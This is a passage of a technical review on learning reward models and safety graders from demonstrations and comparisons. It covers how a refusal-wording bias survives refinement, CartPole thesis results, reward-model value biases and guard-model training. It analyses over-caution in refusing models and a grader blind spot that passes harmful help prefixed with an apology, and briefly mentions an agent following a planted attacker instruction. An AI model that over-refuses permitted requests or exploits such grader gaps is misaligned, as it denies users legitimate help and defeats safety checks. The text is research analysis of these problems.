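Here π_R is the policy that maximizes reward under R minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and w is the weight on demonstrations. The method alternates between training the policy on the current reward and updating the reward to favour demonstrations over the policy's own replies, and the winners of comparisons over the losers. The demonstration part of the update is the maximum-entropy gradient again.

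Joint learning is less affected by noise in a small sample than the standard procedure. Suppose two replies are equally good, 100 demonstrations split 50–50 between them, and 10 comparisons happen to split 6–4 in favour of the first. The standard procedure adds a reward learned from the comparisons to the one implicit in the copied policy, so the final policy gives the first reply 60 per cent of the time. Joint learning pools the evidence and gives it 56/110, or 51 per cent, of the time. The results are the same if 10 demonstrations split 6–4 and 100 comparisons split 50–50.

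Joint learning also handles gaps in the demonstrations better than the standard two-stage method. In a simulation with 50 possible replies, Li and colleagues left the last few out of the demonstrations but included all 50 in the comparisons. A policy that only copies demonstrations gives the missing replies a probability of zero, and the standard second stage multiplies that probability by another number, so it stays at zero. Joint learning gave the missing replies a probability close to the true one.

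Joint learning can improve the policy by moving part of the writers' habit into the reward model, which makes that model a worse grader. Suppose the demonstrations are 800 plain refusals and 200 harmless answers, and 1,000 comparisons between the two types split evenly. The standard procedure leaves the policy refusing 80 per cent of the time, and joint learning lowers this to 65 per cent. But the standard reward model, trained only on the comparisons, has v = 0, while the joint one has v = 0.62.

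In their first language-model experiment, Li and colleagues used public dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 10,000 preferred replies as demonstrations. A separately trained reward model, rather than people, scored the results on a scale with no natural unit. With 5,000 comparisons, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.71 after the standard procedure and 1.17 after joint learning. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 0.90 and 1.19. Joint learning thus gained more when comparisons were scarcer. This matches the claim in the conference version of the paper, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), that the gains are largest when one kind of data is much scarcer than the other.

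Li and colleagues' second experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,100 comparisons. Joint learning averaged 64.8 per cent on six general benchmarks, compared with 61.7 per cent for the model they treat as the standard baseline and 63.2 per cent for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

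They also tested the reward models on RewardBench:

| RewardBench category | Comparisons only | Joint learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Harder chat | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| Safety | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 76.8% |
| Average | 71.2% | 72.6% |

The whole improvement in the average came from reasoning. Accuracy on safety hardly changed, whereas it fell to chance when Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraChat demonstrations alone. However, the two experiments used different methods and perhaps different starting models.

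Li and colleagues also varied w in a simplified version of the method that doesn't train a separate reward model. The average score rose from 63.5 to 63.8 to 64.3 per cent as they reduced w from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001. The differences are small, but they don't support weighting demonstrations heavily. Unlike β, w changes how much the demonstrations count without changing how large a reward difference the learner infers from them.

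### When the agent does better than the demonstration

Joint learning keeps the demonstrations in the loss until the end of training. This prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the learner from dropping a bad example. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above the agent's present and future behaviour. If the agent later outperforms a demonstration, that ranking becomes false, and the loss penalises the reward function for correctly scoring the agent's behaviour higher. A loss below 0.69 then guarantees that the reward function scores the flawed demonstration above the better behaviour.

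In the grader's training data, 5 per cent of the demonstrations are harmful. Suppose the language model now gives only safe replies, and LEOPARD ranks one harmful demonstration above 100 of those replies. Raising the reward for harm by a small amount lowers this part of the loss by almost the same amount, however large the penalty for harm already is. A correct comparison favours a larger penalty, but its effect shrinks as the grader learns to predict it. If the judges are always right and we ignore the other demonstrations, the penalty stops growing at 2.2 with 10 comparisons for each harmful demonstration and at 4.6 with 100, whereas it would keep growing without the harmful demonstration.

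Li and colleagues' objective has the same weakness in a different form. Whenever the policy is less harmful than the demonstrators, the demonstration part of the gradient raises the reward for harm.

Brown and colleagues had the reverse problem on the cliff task. An untrained agent can easily do as badly as a failed demonstration, so they dropped the rule that the agent always does better, but kept the rule that good demonstrations are always better than the agent's behaviour. That was reasonable with demonstrations from the best trained agents, but human demonstrators are often worse than those agents, and a weak demonstrator held back Ibarz and colleagues' agents in Enduro.

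Gao and colleagues also tested automatic rankings, in a variant of D-REX that ranks expert trajectories above ordinary ones. Its average success rate fell from 47 to 45 per cent when they increased the number of comparisons from 100 to 200. They suspect that the automatic rankings contradicted the real preferences. However, the success rate of the method that used only comparisons also fell, from 45 to 42 per cent, so the variant's drop is weak evidence that the rankings and preferences conflicted.

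Their own method uses demonstrations without ranking them above other trajectories. It measures how close each step of a compared trajectory is to the nearest step in a demonstration, and gives closer steps more weight in the trajectory's total reward. A flawed demonstration could therefore give credit to the wrong steps, but the comparisons still determine which trajectory is better. The method averaged 69 per cent with 200 comparisons. With 200 answers from real people, it reached 56 and 70 per cent on two tasks, compared with 2 and 40 per cent for automatic rankings.

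A developer who prefers LEOPARD could instead show people the demonstrations next to the agent's latest behaviour, as Palan and colleagues did in one version of DemPref, and drop any demonstration that people like less. The published experiments don't show how much this would help, because the demonstrations were the best data in both Li and colleagues' robot tests and Brown and colleagues'. On a hopping robot, the demonstrations averaged 3,559 points, while the preferred trajectories in the comparisons averaged 3,025.

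## Whether the initial bias survives the comparisons

The joint-learning experiments used good demonstrations, so they can't show whether comparisons remove a bias left by flawed ones. For a reward function with only two weights, we can calculate the answer, and it depends a great deal on which replies the judges see.

### Pairs that never test the bias

Suppose the developer asks judges to compare only plain refusals with plain harmful help, because people find these pairs easy. The refusal's feature values are always 1 lower for harm and 1 higher for refusal wording than the harmful reply's, so each comparison changes u and v by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their sum stays at −1.56 no matter how many pairs the judges compare.

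That sum is the score of harmful help that opens with a refusal. The harmless answer also keeps its score of 0, because it has neither feature. Refinement therefore can't change the gap between these two replies, which the writers' habit had narrowed.

Whether v, the weight on refusal wording, rises or falls depends on how often the judges choose the refusal. The initial weights put the refusal 4.33 above the harmful reply, which predicts that judges will choose it 98.7 per cent of the time. If they always choose it, v rises from 1.39 to about 3.04 after a thousand of these comparisons with a learning rate of 1. If they choose it 88 per cent of the time, as people's own standard predicts, the gap between the two replies shrinks to 2 and v settles at 0.22.

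| Reply | Before refinement | Judges always choose the refusal | Judges choose it 88% of the time | People's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 1.39 | 3.04 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Plain harmful help | −2.94 | −4.60 | −1.78 | −2 |
| Harmful help that opens with a refusal | −1.56 | −1.56 | −1.56 | −2 |

The apparent correction in the 88 per cent column is luck. The comparisons only show that the refusal should score 2 points more than the harmful reply, and gradient descent splits the necessary change equally between the two weights. Suppose different writers, with no refusal habit, had left the grader neutral about refusal wording, with u = −4.33 and v = 0. The same comparisons would move it to u = −3.17 and v = −1.17, so it would start to penalise refusal wording.

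The argument holds for any number of features. Plain gradient descent only adds multiples of the feature differences to the initial weights. If some combination of features is always the same for both answers in a pair, the weights keep their initial error for that combination. To determine ten weights, a developer needs pairs that differ in at least ten independent ways. The two-feature grader needs one more kind of pair, such as a refusal against a harmless answer.

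One error of this kind is hard to avoid with ordinary preference data. In the earlier example, a neural network had added 3 to the score of every reply to a prompt about nerve agents. Judges usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so both scores include the extra 3 points and the difference between them is unchanged. These comparisons provide no evidence of the error, however many are collected. To reveal it, judges would have to compare replies to different prompts, such as nerve-agent instructions and a harmless answer about locks.

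### What changes with other training methods

Common additions to gradient descent can change u + v, which otherwise stays fixed. To stop weights from growing too large, weight decay shrinks each one slightly at every step. If it removes 0.1 per cent per step, the sum goes from −1.56 to −0.57 after 1,000 steps. The harmful reply with an apology then scores much closer to a harmless answer, although no judge has looked at either. If the developer instead makes the weights decay towards their initial values, the sum stays at −1.56.

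Adaptive optimisers, such as Adam, rescale each weight's steps by the usual size of its gradient. In the grader's case the two gradients are always the same size, so the sum still doesn't change. But if the developer had measured harm on a scale from 0 to 10, plain gradient descent would move u ten times as far as v, while Adam would move both about equally. Adam would therefore change a combination of weights that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged. This change doesn't come from anybody's judgement, so it can increase a bias as easily as reduce it.

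In a neural network, a comparison of A and B also changes the scores of replies that nobody compared. For a small learning rate η, the score of a third reply C changes by about

η · (μ − P) · (g_C · (g_A − g_B)),

where μ and P are the judge's answer and the model's prediction, as before, and g lists how much each of the network's parameters affects a reply's score. The dot product measures how similarly the network treats C and the two compared replies. In the linear grader, g is just the list of features. When A is a refusal, B is harmful help and C combines the two, the product is (1 × −1) + (1 × 1) = 0.

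In a network the product will rarely be exactly zero, so the score of C will usually change. When refusals win, it rises if the network treats an apology followed by instructions as a kind of refusal, and falls if the network treats it as a kind of harmful help. To make sure the score falls, a developer needs to show judges the combination.

### How fast a tested bias shrinks

Comparing refusals with harmless answers does test v, but the initial value still matters if the learner treats it as evidence. Suppose the learner's belief about v after the first stage is a normal distribution with mean 1.39 and variance 0.25. It then sees n comparisons between replies that differ only in refusal wording, and the judges split evenly. The most probable value of v satisfies

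4 · (1.39 − v) = n · (σ(v) − 0.5),

where σ is the logistic function and the 4 is one divided by the variance. The left side is the pull back towards the initial value, and the right side is the pull of the comparisons. With n = 20, they balance at v = 0.63, where both sides are about 3. A developer who fits a single set of weights, with a penalty for moving away from the initial ones, gets the same result if the penalty is 2 · (v − 1.39)².

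| Comparisons | v if judges split evenly | v if judges favour refusal wording 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.62 |

A variance of 0.25 is about what 25 demonstrations would justify. The developer has 1,000, which justify a variance 40 times smaller. Because the writers have repeated their habit in that many more demonstrations, correcting it also takes 40 times as many comparisons, with 800 needed to bring v down to 0.63 and 4,000 to bring it down to 0.19.

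A learner with no prior belief can also keep some of the bias if training stops early. With a learning rate of 0.01 and one pass through the data, 100 evenly split comparisons lower v only from 1.39 to 1.11, while 1,000 lower it to 0.12.

In the last column of the table, the judges have a milder form of the writers' habit. As comparisons increase, v approaches 0.62, the logarithm of 65/35, instead of zero. Judges who favoured refusal wording 80 per cent of the time would leave v unchanged. A developer who has the same people write and judge the replies risks leaving the bias in place.

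### Two experiments with a balancing pole

These calculations assume that refinement at least moves the reward towards the judges' answers, but in practice it can make the reward worse. The DemPref user study couldn't isolate the effect of comparisons on a biased reward, but two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology tested the two-stage method with flawed demonstrations. Both used CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each run lasts 500 steps, and the agent earns a point for each step the pole stays upright.

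Ogurlu (2024), in *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning by integrating human feedback*, first learned a reward with AIRL and then refined it with comparisons. Two perfect demonstrations were enough for AIRL to learn a reward that produced perfect behaviour. AIRL did noticeably worse with flawed demonstrations from a partly trained agent that averaged 474 points (standard deviation 64), and it did worse with 20 of them than with 60.

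The refinement stage then used 100 comparisons for the reward learned from 20 demonstrations and 300 for the one learned from 60. New agents trained on the refined rewards scored about 160 on average, worse than agents trained on the AIRL reward alone. Ogurlu suggests that the first stage had learned a reward far from the true one, which misled the second stage. The thesis doesn't test this explanation or include agents that learned from comparisons alone, and it averages results over only four random seeds.

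Batrineanu (2024) did include such agents in *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, a study of whether demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons an agent needs. Batrineanu produced flawed demonstrations by giving an expert agent a 10 per cent chance of taking a random action and a 20 per cent chance of switching between expert and random behaviour. The table gives some of the CartPole results, each averaged over five seeds.

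| Demonstrations | Number of demonstrations | Number of comparisons | Score out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 250 | 171.3 |
| None | 0 | 1,400 | 207.6 |
| Optimal | 20 | 10 | 424.9 |
| Optimal | 60 | 10 | 395.9 |
| Flawed | 150 | 250 | 10.6 |
| Flawed | 500 | 250 | 37.9 |
| Flawed | 800 | 800 | 92.1 |
| Flawed | 1,400 | 1,400 | 108.5 |

With optimal demonstrations, the agent needed 10 comparisons to do better than an agent with 1,400 comparisons and no demonstrations. Batrineanu calls this a reduction of about 93 per cent, but it is 99 per cent. The 10 comparisons probably contributed very little, because agents with optimal demonstrations had already reached an average of almost 500 during the first stage.

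The agent that learned from comparisons alone was also a weak benchmark. Batrineanu counts CartPole as solved at 195 points, but that threshold is for CartPole-v0, where a run stops after 200 steps. In the 500-step version, the agent's score of 207.6 means it kept the pole up for about two-fifths of a full run.

Even so, every agent that started from flawed demonstrations did worse than this benchmark. The best scored about half as much, and the worst scored 10.6. In the standard version of the task, an agent that pushes at random usually keeps the pole up for about 20 steps, so the worst agent's learned reward may have been steering it towards failure.

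The methods ranked differently on the second task, in which the agent swings up a pendulum and keeps it upright. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The agent trained on comparisons alone scored −317.7 in the results table, although the text gives −131.8. The best agent with flawed demonstrations scored −332.0, and the best with optimal ones scored −558.0. Batrineanu suggests that the varied behaviour in the flawed demonstrations helped the agent explore. But the standard deviations are between 320 and 500, so the results don't reliably show which method was best.

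### Surviving bias or new damage

Ogurlu's rewards got worse after refinement, so the second stage must have added errors of its own. If the initial bias had merely survived, the rewards would have stayed about as good as before. Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern in the two-stage baseline that LEOPARD beat. Batrineanu's results with flawed demonstrations could reflect either a surviving bias or new errors, because the thesis doesn't report how well agents did on the AIRL reward before refinement. Starting from that reward did, however, work worse than starting from scratch.

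Comparisons could do damage because they carry little information once an agent is fairly good. Two clips in which the pole stays up earn the same true reward. If the agent balanced the pole as reliably as Ogurlu's demonstrator, about 95 per cent of short clips would contain no failure, and about nine pairs in ten would be ties. Both theses used simulated judges. A simulated judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model answers ties at random, so most of 100 comparisons would be noise, and a network that fits them closely could lose what it had learned. Neither thesis includes a check for this.

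The flaws in the demonstrations also differed. Batrineanu's were mostly random slips, which did the least damage of any flaw in the two-weight grader. Ogurlu's came from a policy that had not finished learning and probably made the same mistakes repeatedly, which is closer to the writers' refusal habit. Neither thesis examines which errors the reward functions contained before and after refinement. Both measure only how well an agent performed, so they can't show whether a particular bias survived.

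### Success with feedback on single actions

Ezzeddine, Mourad and colleagues (2018) reported success with non-optimal demonstrations in *Combination of learning from non-optimal demonstrations and feedbacks*, and the Delft theses drew on their method. Batrineanu describes three phases. First, the agent infers a reward and an initial policy from flawed demonstrations. Next, a person watches the agent and presses a key when it does something wrong, continuing until satisfied with its behaviour. The agent treats no key press as approval. Finally, the agent combines the improved policy with the original demonstrations and infers the reward again. The researchers tested the method on a grid world, a motorway driving task and a robot.

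Several differences could explain why this worked better. A key press identifies the wrong action, whereas a comparison of two clips only shows which has the higher total reward. The person also kept going until the behaviour was good, while the Delft experiments stopped after a fixed number of comparisons. Finally, the method infers the reward from already corrected behaviour instead of adjusting a faulty reward directly. In a follow-up, *Learning from Demonstrations and Human Evaluative Feedbacks*, Araabi, Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues (2020) combined right-or-wrong feedback with sparse, flawed demonstrations in a single optimisation, and reported that this worked where standard IRL failed.

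This kind of feedback works for mistakes that a person would want to stop. The refusal habit is harder to correct, because a plain refusal to a dangerous request is acceptable. The person would press no key, and the learner would count that as approval. The grader would keep its preference for refusal wording, or even strengthen it, although the person would be just as happy with a harmless answer.

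### Values that language models keep

Experiments with language models come closer to the grader's situation. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the stances a model takes on contested subjects such as abortion, first while it learns to copy example replies and then while it trains on comparisons. The second stage used two popular preference datasets and three algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the policy on a reward model's scores; direct preference optimisation (DPO); and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. With all three algorithms, the stances the model had learned from the example replies stayed largely the same.

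PPO and DPO normally penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, which would explain some of this stability. But SimPO has no such penalty, and the stances were also stable under it. The unchanged-direction argument is another possible explanation. If both replies in most pairs take the same stance on abortion, or if neither mentions it, the comparisons contain almost no information about which stance people prefer.

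*Value Drifts* measured the policy, whereas Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model, adding an output that gives a score, and training it on comparisons. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models, six from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Google's Gemma 2 family. They gave each model 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score a large set of single words as answers.

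The researchers sorted the words with a dictionary compiled by psychologists. It has one list for agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and another for communion, relationships with other people ("love", "family"). The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

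Of the ten words or word fragments that the Gemma-based models scored highest, on average five were about communion, such as "love", and none were about agency, such as "freedom". For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave these words before any reward training. Christian and colleagues also calculated which reward function would turn one language model into the other. Under the exponential rule, this reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer. They weighted it by the answer's average probability under the two models to keep very unlikely answers from dominating. For turning Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" had the highest value, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. They repeated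 this for 21 pairings of models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time.

### How much preference data it takes

The ten public models differed in more than their starting point, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They trained a Llama model (3 billion parameters) and a Gemma model (2 billion) on the same comparisons with the same settings, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over two passes through the data. They used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser with weight decay, so the exact version of the unchanged-direction argument doesn't apply.

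With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart. The comparisons moved both models in the expected direction. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families" and lowered them for words such as "accuracy". But the rankings of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed.

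At 16 comparisons per step, a third of the run is roughly 50,000 comparisons, so the rankings settled before the first pass through the dataset was complete. The reward models were still learning to some extent. In the Llama-based model, about one in eight pairs of words across the whole vocabulary changed order between step 4,000 and the end of training.

Larger datasets narrowed the final gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took about 100,000 to bring the two close together, and the source of the comparisons made little difference. It is unclear why longer runs helped when the scores in shorter runs had already levelled off. The learning rate may have fallen towards the end of each run, as it does in many training schedules, which would stop the scores from changing regardless of their values.

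The figure of 100,000 also depends on the models. When Christian and colleagues added a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, it preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Its preference didn't weaken during training and may have grown, and it still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest amount of data.

They also looked at reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions. Those researchers had used a regulariser, an extra loss term that preserved the original model's ability to write text. It may have worked like the firm prior in the two-weight calculation and also preserved some of the original values. But these models used different data and a different training method from the 100,000-comparison runs, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

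### Pretraining and demonstrations

A bias from pretraining resembles one from demonstrations in some ways. A language model learns by imitating an enormous amount of human text, which the maximum-entropy method would treat as demonstrations. Whatever people often write then gets a high implicit reward, whether or not anyone wants more of it. In both cases, the comparisons come later and are far fewer than the examples that produced the bias.

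But the reward model doesn't start out scoring replies by that implicit reward. Its scoring output is usually new, so it has to learn every score from the comparisons. It inherits the network underneath, which determines which replies it treats as similar and therefore how it extends the judges' answers to replies they never saw. The grader's scores, by contrast, already reflect the refusal habit when refinement begins, so a developer can't use results about inherited networks to work out how many comparisons it would take to remove the habit.

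The experiments also measure disagreement between reward models, not distance from a correct answer. Nobody has established how high "freedom" should rank, and preference data probably contains few relevant pairs. Two reward models that still disagree after learning from the same comparisons must have kept something they didn't learn from them, but models that agree may have kept the same error. A narrowing gap between Llama and Gemma is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that either model has moved closer to what people want.

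### One reward model before and after

In *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project and had human answers to check them against. The earlier model was trained on comparisons about summaries, web-based answers and following instructions. The later one was trained on the same data plus 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Both stages used comparisons, so the initial errors didn't come directly from demonstrations, but the study shows how further training affected individual judgements.

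The earlier model matched the human choice in 57 per cent of the new pairs, and the later one in 74 per cent.

| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the human | Agreed | 26% |
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% |

Training therefore corrected about three-fifths of the initial disagreements. It also reversed about one in seven of the pairs that the earlier model had got right, or 8 per cent of the whole set. The later model had trained on these pairs, so its failures aren't due to unfamiliar replies.

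Some of these disagreements may not be failures of the model. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each reply for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in 73 per cent of pairs the labels gave no reason to prefer either reply. In the remaining pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the human's in 86 per cent of those that both reward models got right, but in only 34 per cent of those that both got wrong. If human choices were coin flips on half of all pairs, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 75 per cent of the choices, and two perfect models that broke ties independently would produce the "agreed, then disagreed" pattern in 12.5 per cent of pairs. The observed figure is lower, at 8 per cent, so noisy answers could account for all of it.

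The study's other measurement depends less on individual answers. Revel and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each of 19 features added to a reply's reward, with the others held constant. Before training on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, a harmless reply scored 0.85 lower than a harmful one, and afterwards it scored 2.09 higher. Comparisons that tested harmlessness directly reversed the sign of its weight.

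The weight on eloquence, which the researchers count as a feature the model was not supposed to learn, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. It could still be falling, as v was after the first 20 comparisons, in which case more comparisons from the same judges would lower it further. But 0.81 could also be the final value for judges who like eloquent replies, as 0.62 was for judges who favoured refusal wording 65 per cent of the time.

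## Training graders for safety tests

A reward model trained on comparisons can rank two replies. In a safety test, however, a language model usually gives one reply to each prompt, and the developer needs to know whether that reply is acceptable.

### What a grader receives and returns

*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how graders generally work. A grader receives the test prompt, one or two replies, and a scoring guide that states the task and criteria. It returns a score from 1 to 5, a choice between the two replies, or a yes-or-no answer on whether a reply meets a requirement. Many graders also write a critique that explains the verdict.

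In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grader also receives an image, a risk label and a reference reply, because what counts as appropriate depends on the request and its risk. The grader answers Yes, No or Invalid and gives a short reason.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) study a commercial grader called Jev, which returns only a probability. They ask it whether a reply meaningfully helps to cause harm and, in a separate request, whether the reply declines or deflects. These are features h and r of the two-feature grader. Because the answers are separate, a developer can count harmful replies without giving credit for refusal wording.

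The scoring guide can introduce a bias before any training. Under the guide in *Two to Tango* (2026), a good response to an unsafe request should refuse and may add safe high-level guidance. A grader who follows it will prefer a plain refusal to a harmless answer without refusal wording, so a positive v would be correct under this guide. A developer who considers the two responses equally good has to write that into the guide.

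When a safety test involves an agent that browses the web or uses other tools, the grader reads a transcript of everything the agent did. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) warns that a single score can hide when the unsafe action happened. Suppose one agent refuses at once, while another follows an instruction planted by an attacker and stops only when it reaches a page that asks for a password. Both leave the task undone, so a reward model may score them about equally. The researchers instead have a language model compare two complete transcripts of the same task and pick the safer one. Each transcript's score is its number of wins against the others in its group, with a tie counting as half. This score only ranks the transcripts within their group, so the best of four can score 3 even if all four are unsafe.

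A reward model has the same limitation, because its scores have no natural zero. It becomes a grader once the developer chooses a threshold and treats every reply that scores below it as unsafe. After the first stage of training, the two-feature grader scores a harmless answer 0, harmful help with an apology −1.56 and plain harmful help −2.94. Any threshold between −1.56 and 0 classifies all four types of reply correctly, despite the bias. But if the developer picks the threshold using labelled examples in which no harmful reply contains an apology, any threshold between −2.94 and 0 will classify those examples correctly. Almost half of that range lets through harmful replies that contain an apology.

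### Examples of safe replies and examples of grading

Developers can train a grader on two kinds of demonstration. One is an example of safe behaviour, such as a good reply to a dangerous request. The other is an example of good grading, which pairs a good or bad reply with the correct verdict and perhaps the reasons for it.

Learning from safe replies is IRL because the learner has to infer what the writers wanted. Learning from gradings resembles IRL in that it also starts from expert examples, but supervised fine-tuning only teaches the grader to reproduce the experts' verdicts. A developer could apply IRL to the gradings, but this would infer a reward for well-written gradings rather than for safe replies.

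IRL and graders that imitate verdicts inherit different flaws. The writers' refusal habit led to v = 1.39 because IRL depends on how often the writers apologise. A grader that imitates verdicts doesn't depend on that frequency. If people judge replies purely on harm, an apology doesn't help predict the verdict once the harm is known, even if 80 per cent of replies contain one. The grader can learn this if its examples include harmful replies both with and without apologies.

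A grader trained on human verdicts inherits the errors in them. If people skim, and wrongly pass 30 per cent of the replies that apologise and then help, most verdicts on these replies are still "unsafe", and the grader can learn to fail them. If people wrongly pass 60 per cent, the grader will learn to pass such replies too.

The difference is easy to miss in practice. The documentation of OpenJudge, a toolkit for training graders, lists supervised fine-tuning as one of three methods and recommends it for initialising a model before preference training. But the examples it supplies are high-quality answers to users' questions, so they teach the model to answer well rather than to grade. The next stage fits a Bradley-Terry model to pairs of answers. Demonstrations come before comparisons, as usual, but the first stage does not infer a reward, and the data concern helpfulness rather than safety.

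### Graders that imitate verdicts

Some developers rely on written rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had a language model check replies against a list of rules, such as "a refusal should not be judgmental", and used the results as a training reward. They argue that preferences from annotators without precise instructions can make a model overly cautious or give it an undesirable style. Rules are also easier to update than a set of human comparisons. Their method reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline that used human feedback. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right and the share of true cases found, with a maximum of 100.) The score measures the trained model's safety behaviour, so it doesn't directly show how accurate the grader was.

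Companies also release guard models, which screen prompts and replies for harm. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) say in *GuardReasoner* that these models typically learn by plain supervised fine-tuning. Their own guard model, also called GuardReasoner, adds a second stage, which makes it one of the existing systems most similar to a grader that learns from demonstrations and then from comparisons.

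In the first stage, GPT-4o receives a prompt, a reply and the correct labels, and writes reasoning that leads to those labels. GuardReasoner learns to imitate about 127,000 of these gradings. In the second stage, GuardReasoner grades each example several times. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a right one over a wrong one. Examples with more wrong verdicts get more weight.

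These comparisons are between two gradings of the same reply, and the existing label determines which one wins, so human judges cannot correct the labels at this stage. Across 13 benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 5.74 F1 points higher than GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and 20.84 points higher than Llama Guard 3, a guard model of the same size.

The second stage skips any example that the model grades wrong every time, because there is no correct verdict to prefer over the wrong ones. To recover some of these examples, Liu and colleagues add verdicts from models they trained on different parts of the data. But if all of these models pass harmful replies that open with an apology, no training pair will include that error.

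*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports a bias caused by imitation itself. Heavy supervised fine-tuning made its guard model over-cautious, so it flagged harmless inputs as harmful more often. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on separate examples, with a language model rewarding answers that matched the correct ones. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same input, so it too learns nothing from an input that every attempt gets wrong.

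More examples may not help much after the first few thousand. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained a guard model to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The guard model's performance rose quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples and levelled off beyond 5,000. A developer who already has 5,000 graded examples would probably gain more from new kinds of examples.

Wang and colleagues trained graders on a larger scale and for many purposes, including safety. For each item, a language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 20 gradings, and those whose verdict matched the known label became the preferred ones. This produced 680,000 preference pairs. In 70 per cent of them, the gradings include a critique. Another 15 per cent contain only the verdict, because the few words that determine the verdict in a long critique otherwise get a weak training signal. In the last 15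 per cent, the model has to reconstruct a reply from the grading it received.

Training applies an imitation loss and a DPO loss to each pair at the same time, so it is closer to joint learning than to refinement. Wang and colleagues report that imitation alone did worse. The table shows average results on their 13 benchmarks.

| Grader | Choosing between two replies (7 benchmarks) | Rating one reply (4 benchmarks, correlation with reference ratings) | Yes-or-no verdicts (2 benchmarks) |
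|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 0.75 | 85.5% |
| Trained grader, 8 billion parameters | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |
| Trained grader, 12 billion parameters | 81.5% | 0.70 | 84.1% |
| Trained grader, 70 billion parameters | 84.3% | 0.76 | 85.6% |

The advantage over GPT-4o is clear only for choosing between two replies, but the researchers ran most of those benchmarks twice, with the replies reordered the second time, and reported the better run. This inflates the scores of any grader that is sensitive to order. Safety tests more often need a yes-or-no verdict, and on the two yes-or-no benchmarks the largest trained grader and GPT-4o were practically equal. One of these benchmarks tests factual support and the other tests instruction-following, so neither is about safety.

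### Rewards inferred from refusals

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents DR-IRL, a method that uses IRL in the strict sense. It infers a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. Safety datasets often contain many examples of common hazards and few of rare ones, so the researchers collected 1,000 harmful instructions for each category.

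A language model wrote the demonstrations. Each is a few draft steps of reasoning, with at most five words per step, followed by a refusal. The reward models learn by Li and colleagues' method from *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, with the current model's own replies as negative examples. Cheng and colleagues then use the rewards to train language models, but they don't refine the rewards with comparisons or use them as graders in a safety test.

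Every demonstration is a refusal, because the model was instructed to explain why it refused. If the two-feature grader learned from such data, v would be the logarithm of 1/0, which has no finite value, so the weight on refusal wording would keep growing until training stopped.

Some of the refusals also give bad reasons. In one published sample, the user claims that rural children aren't as smart as city children. In the demonstration, the assistant refuses to answer, citing a language barrier and calling the claim off-topic. A reward model that learns from this will give a high score to a nonsensical refusal, although explaining why the claim is wrong would be more useful and just as safe.

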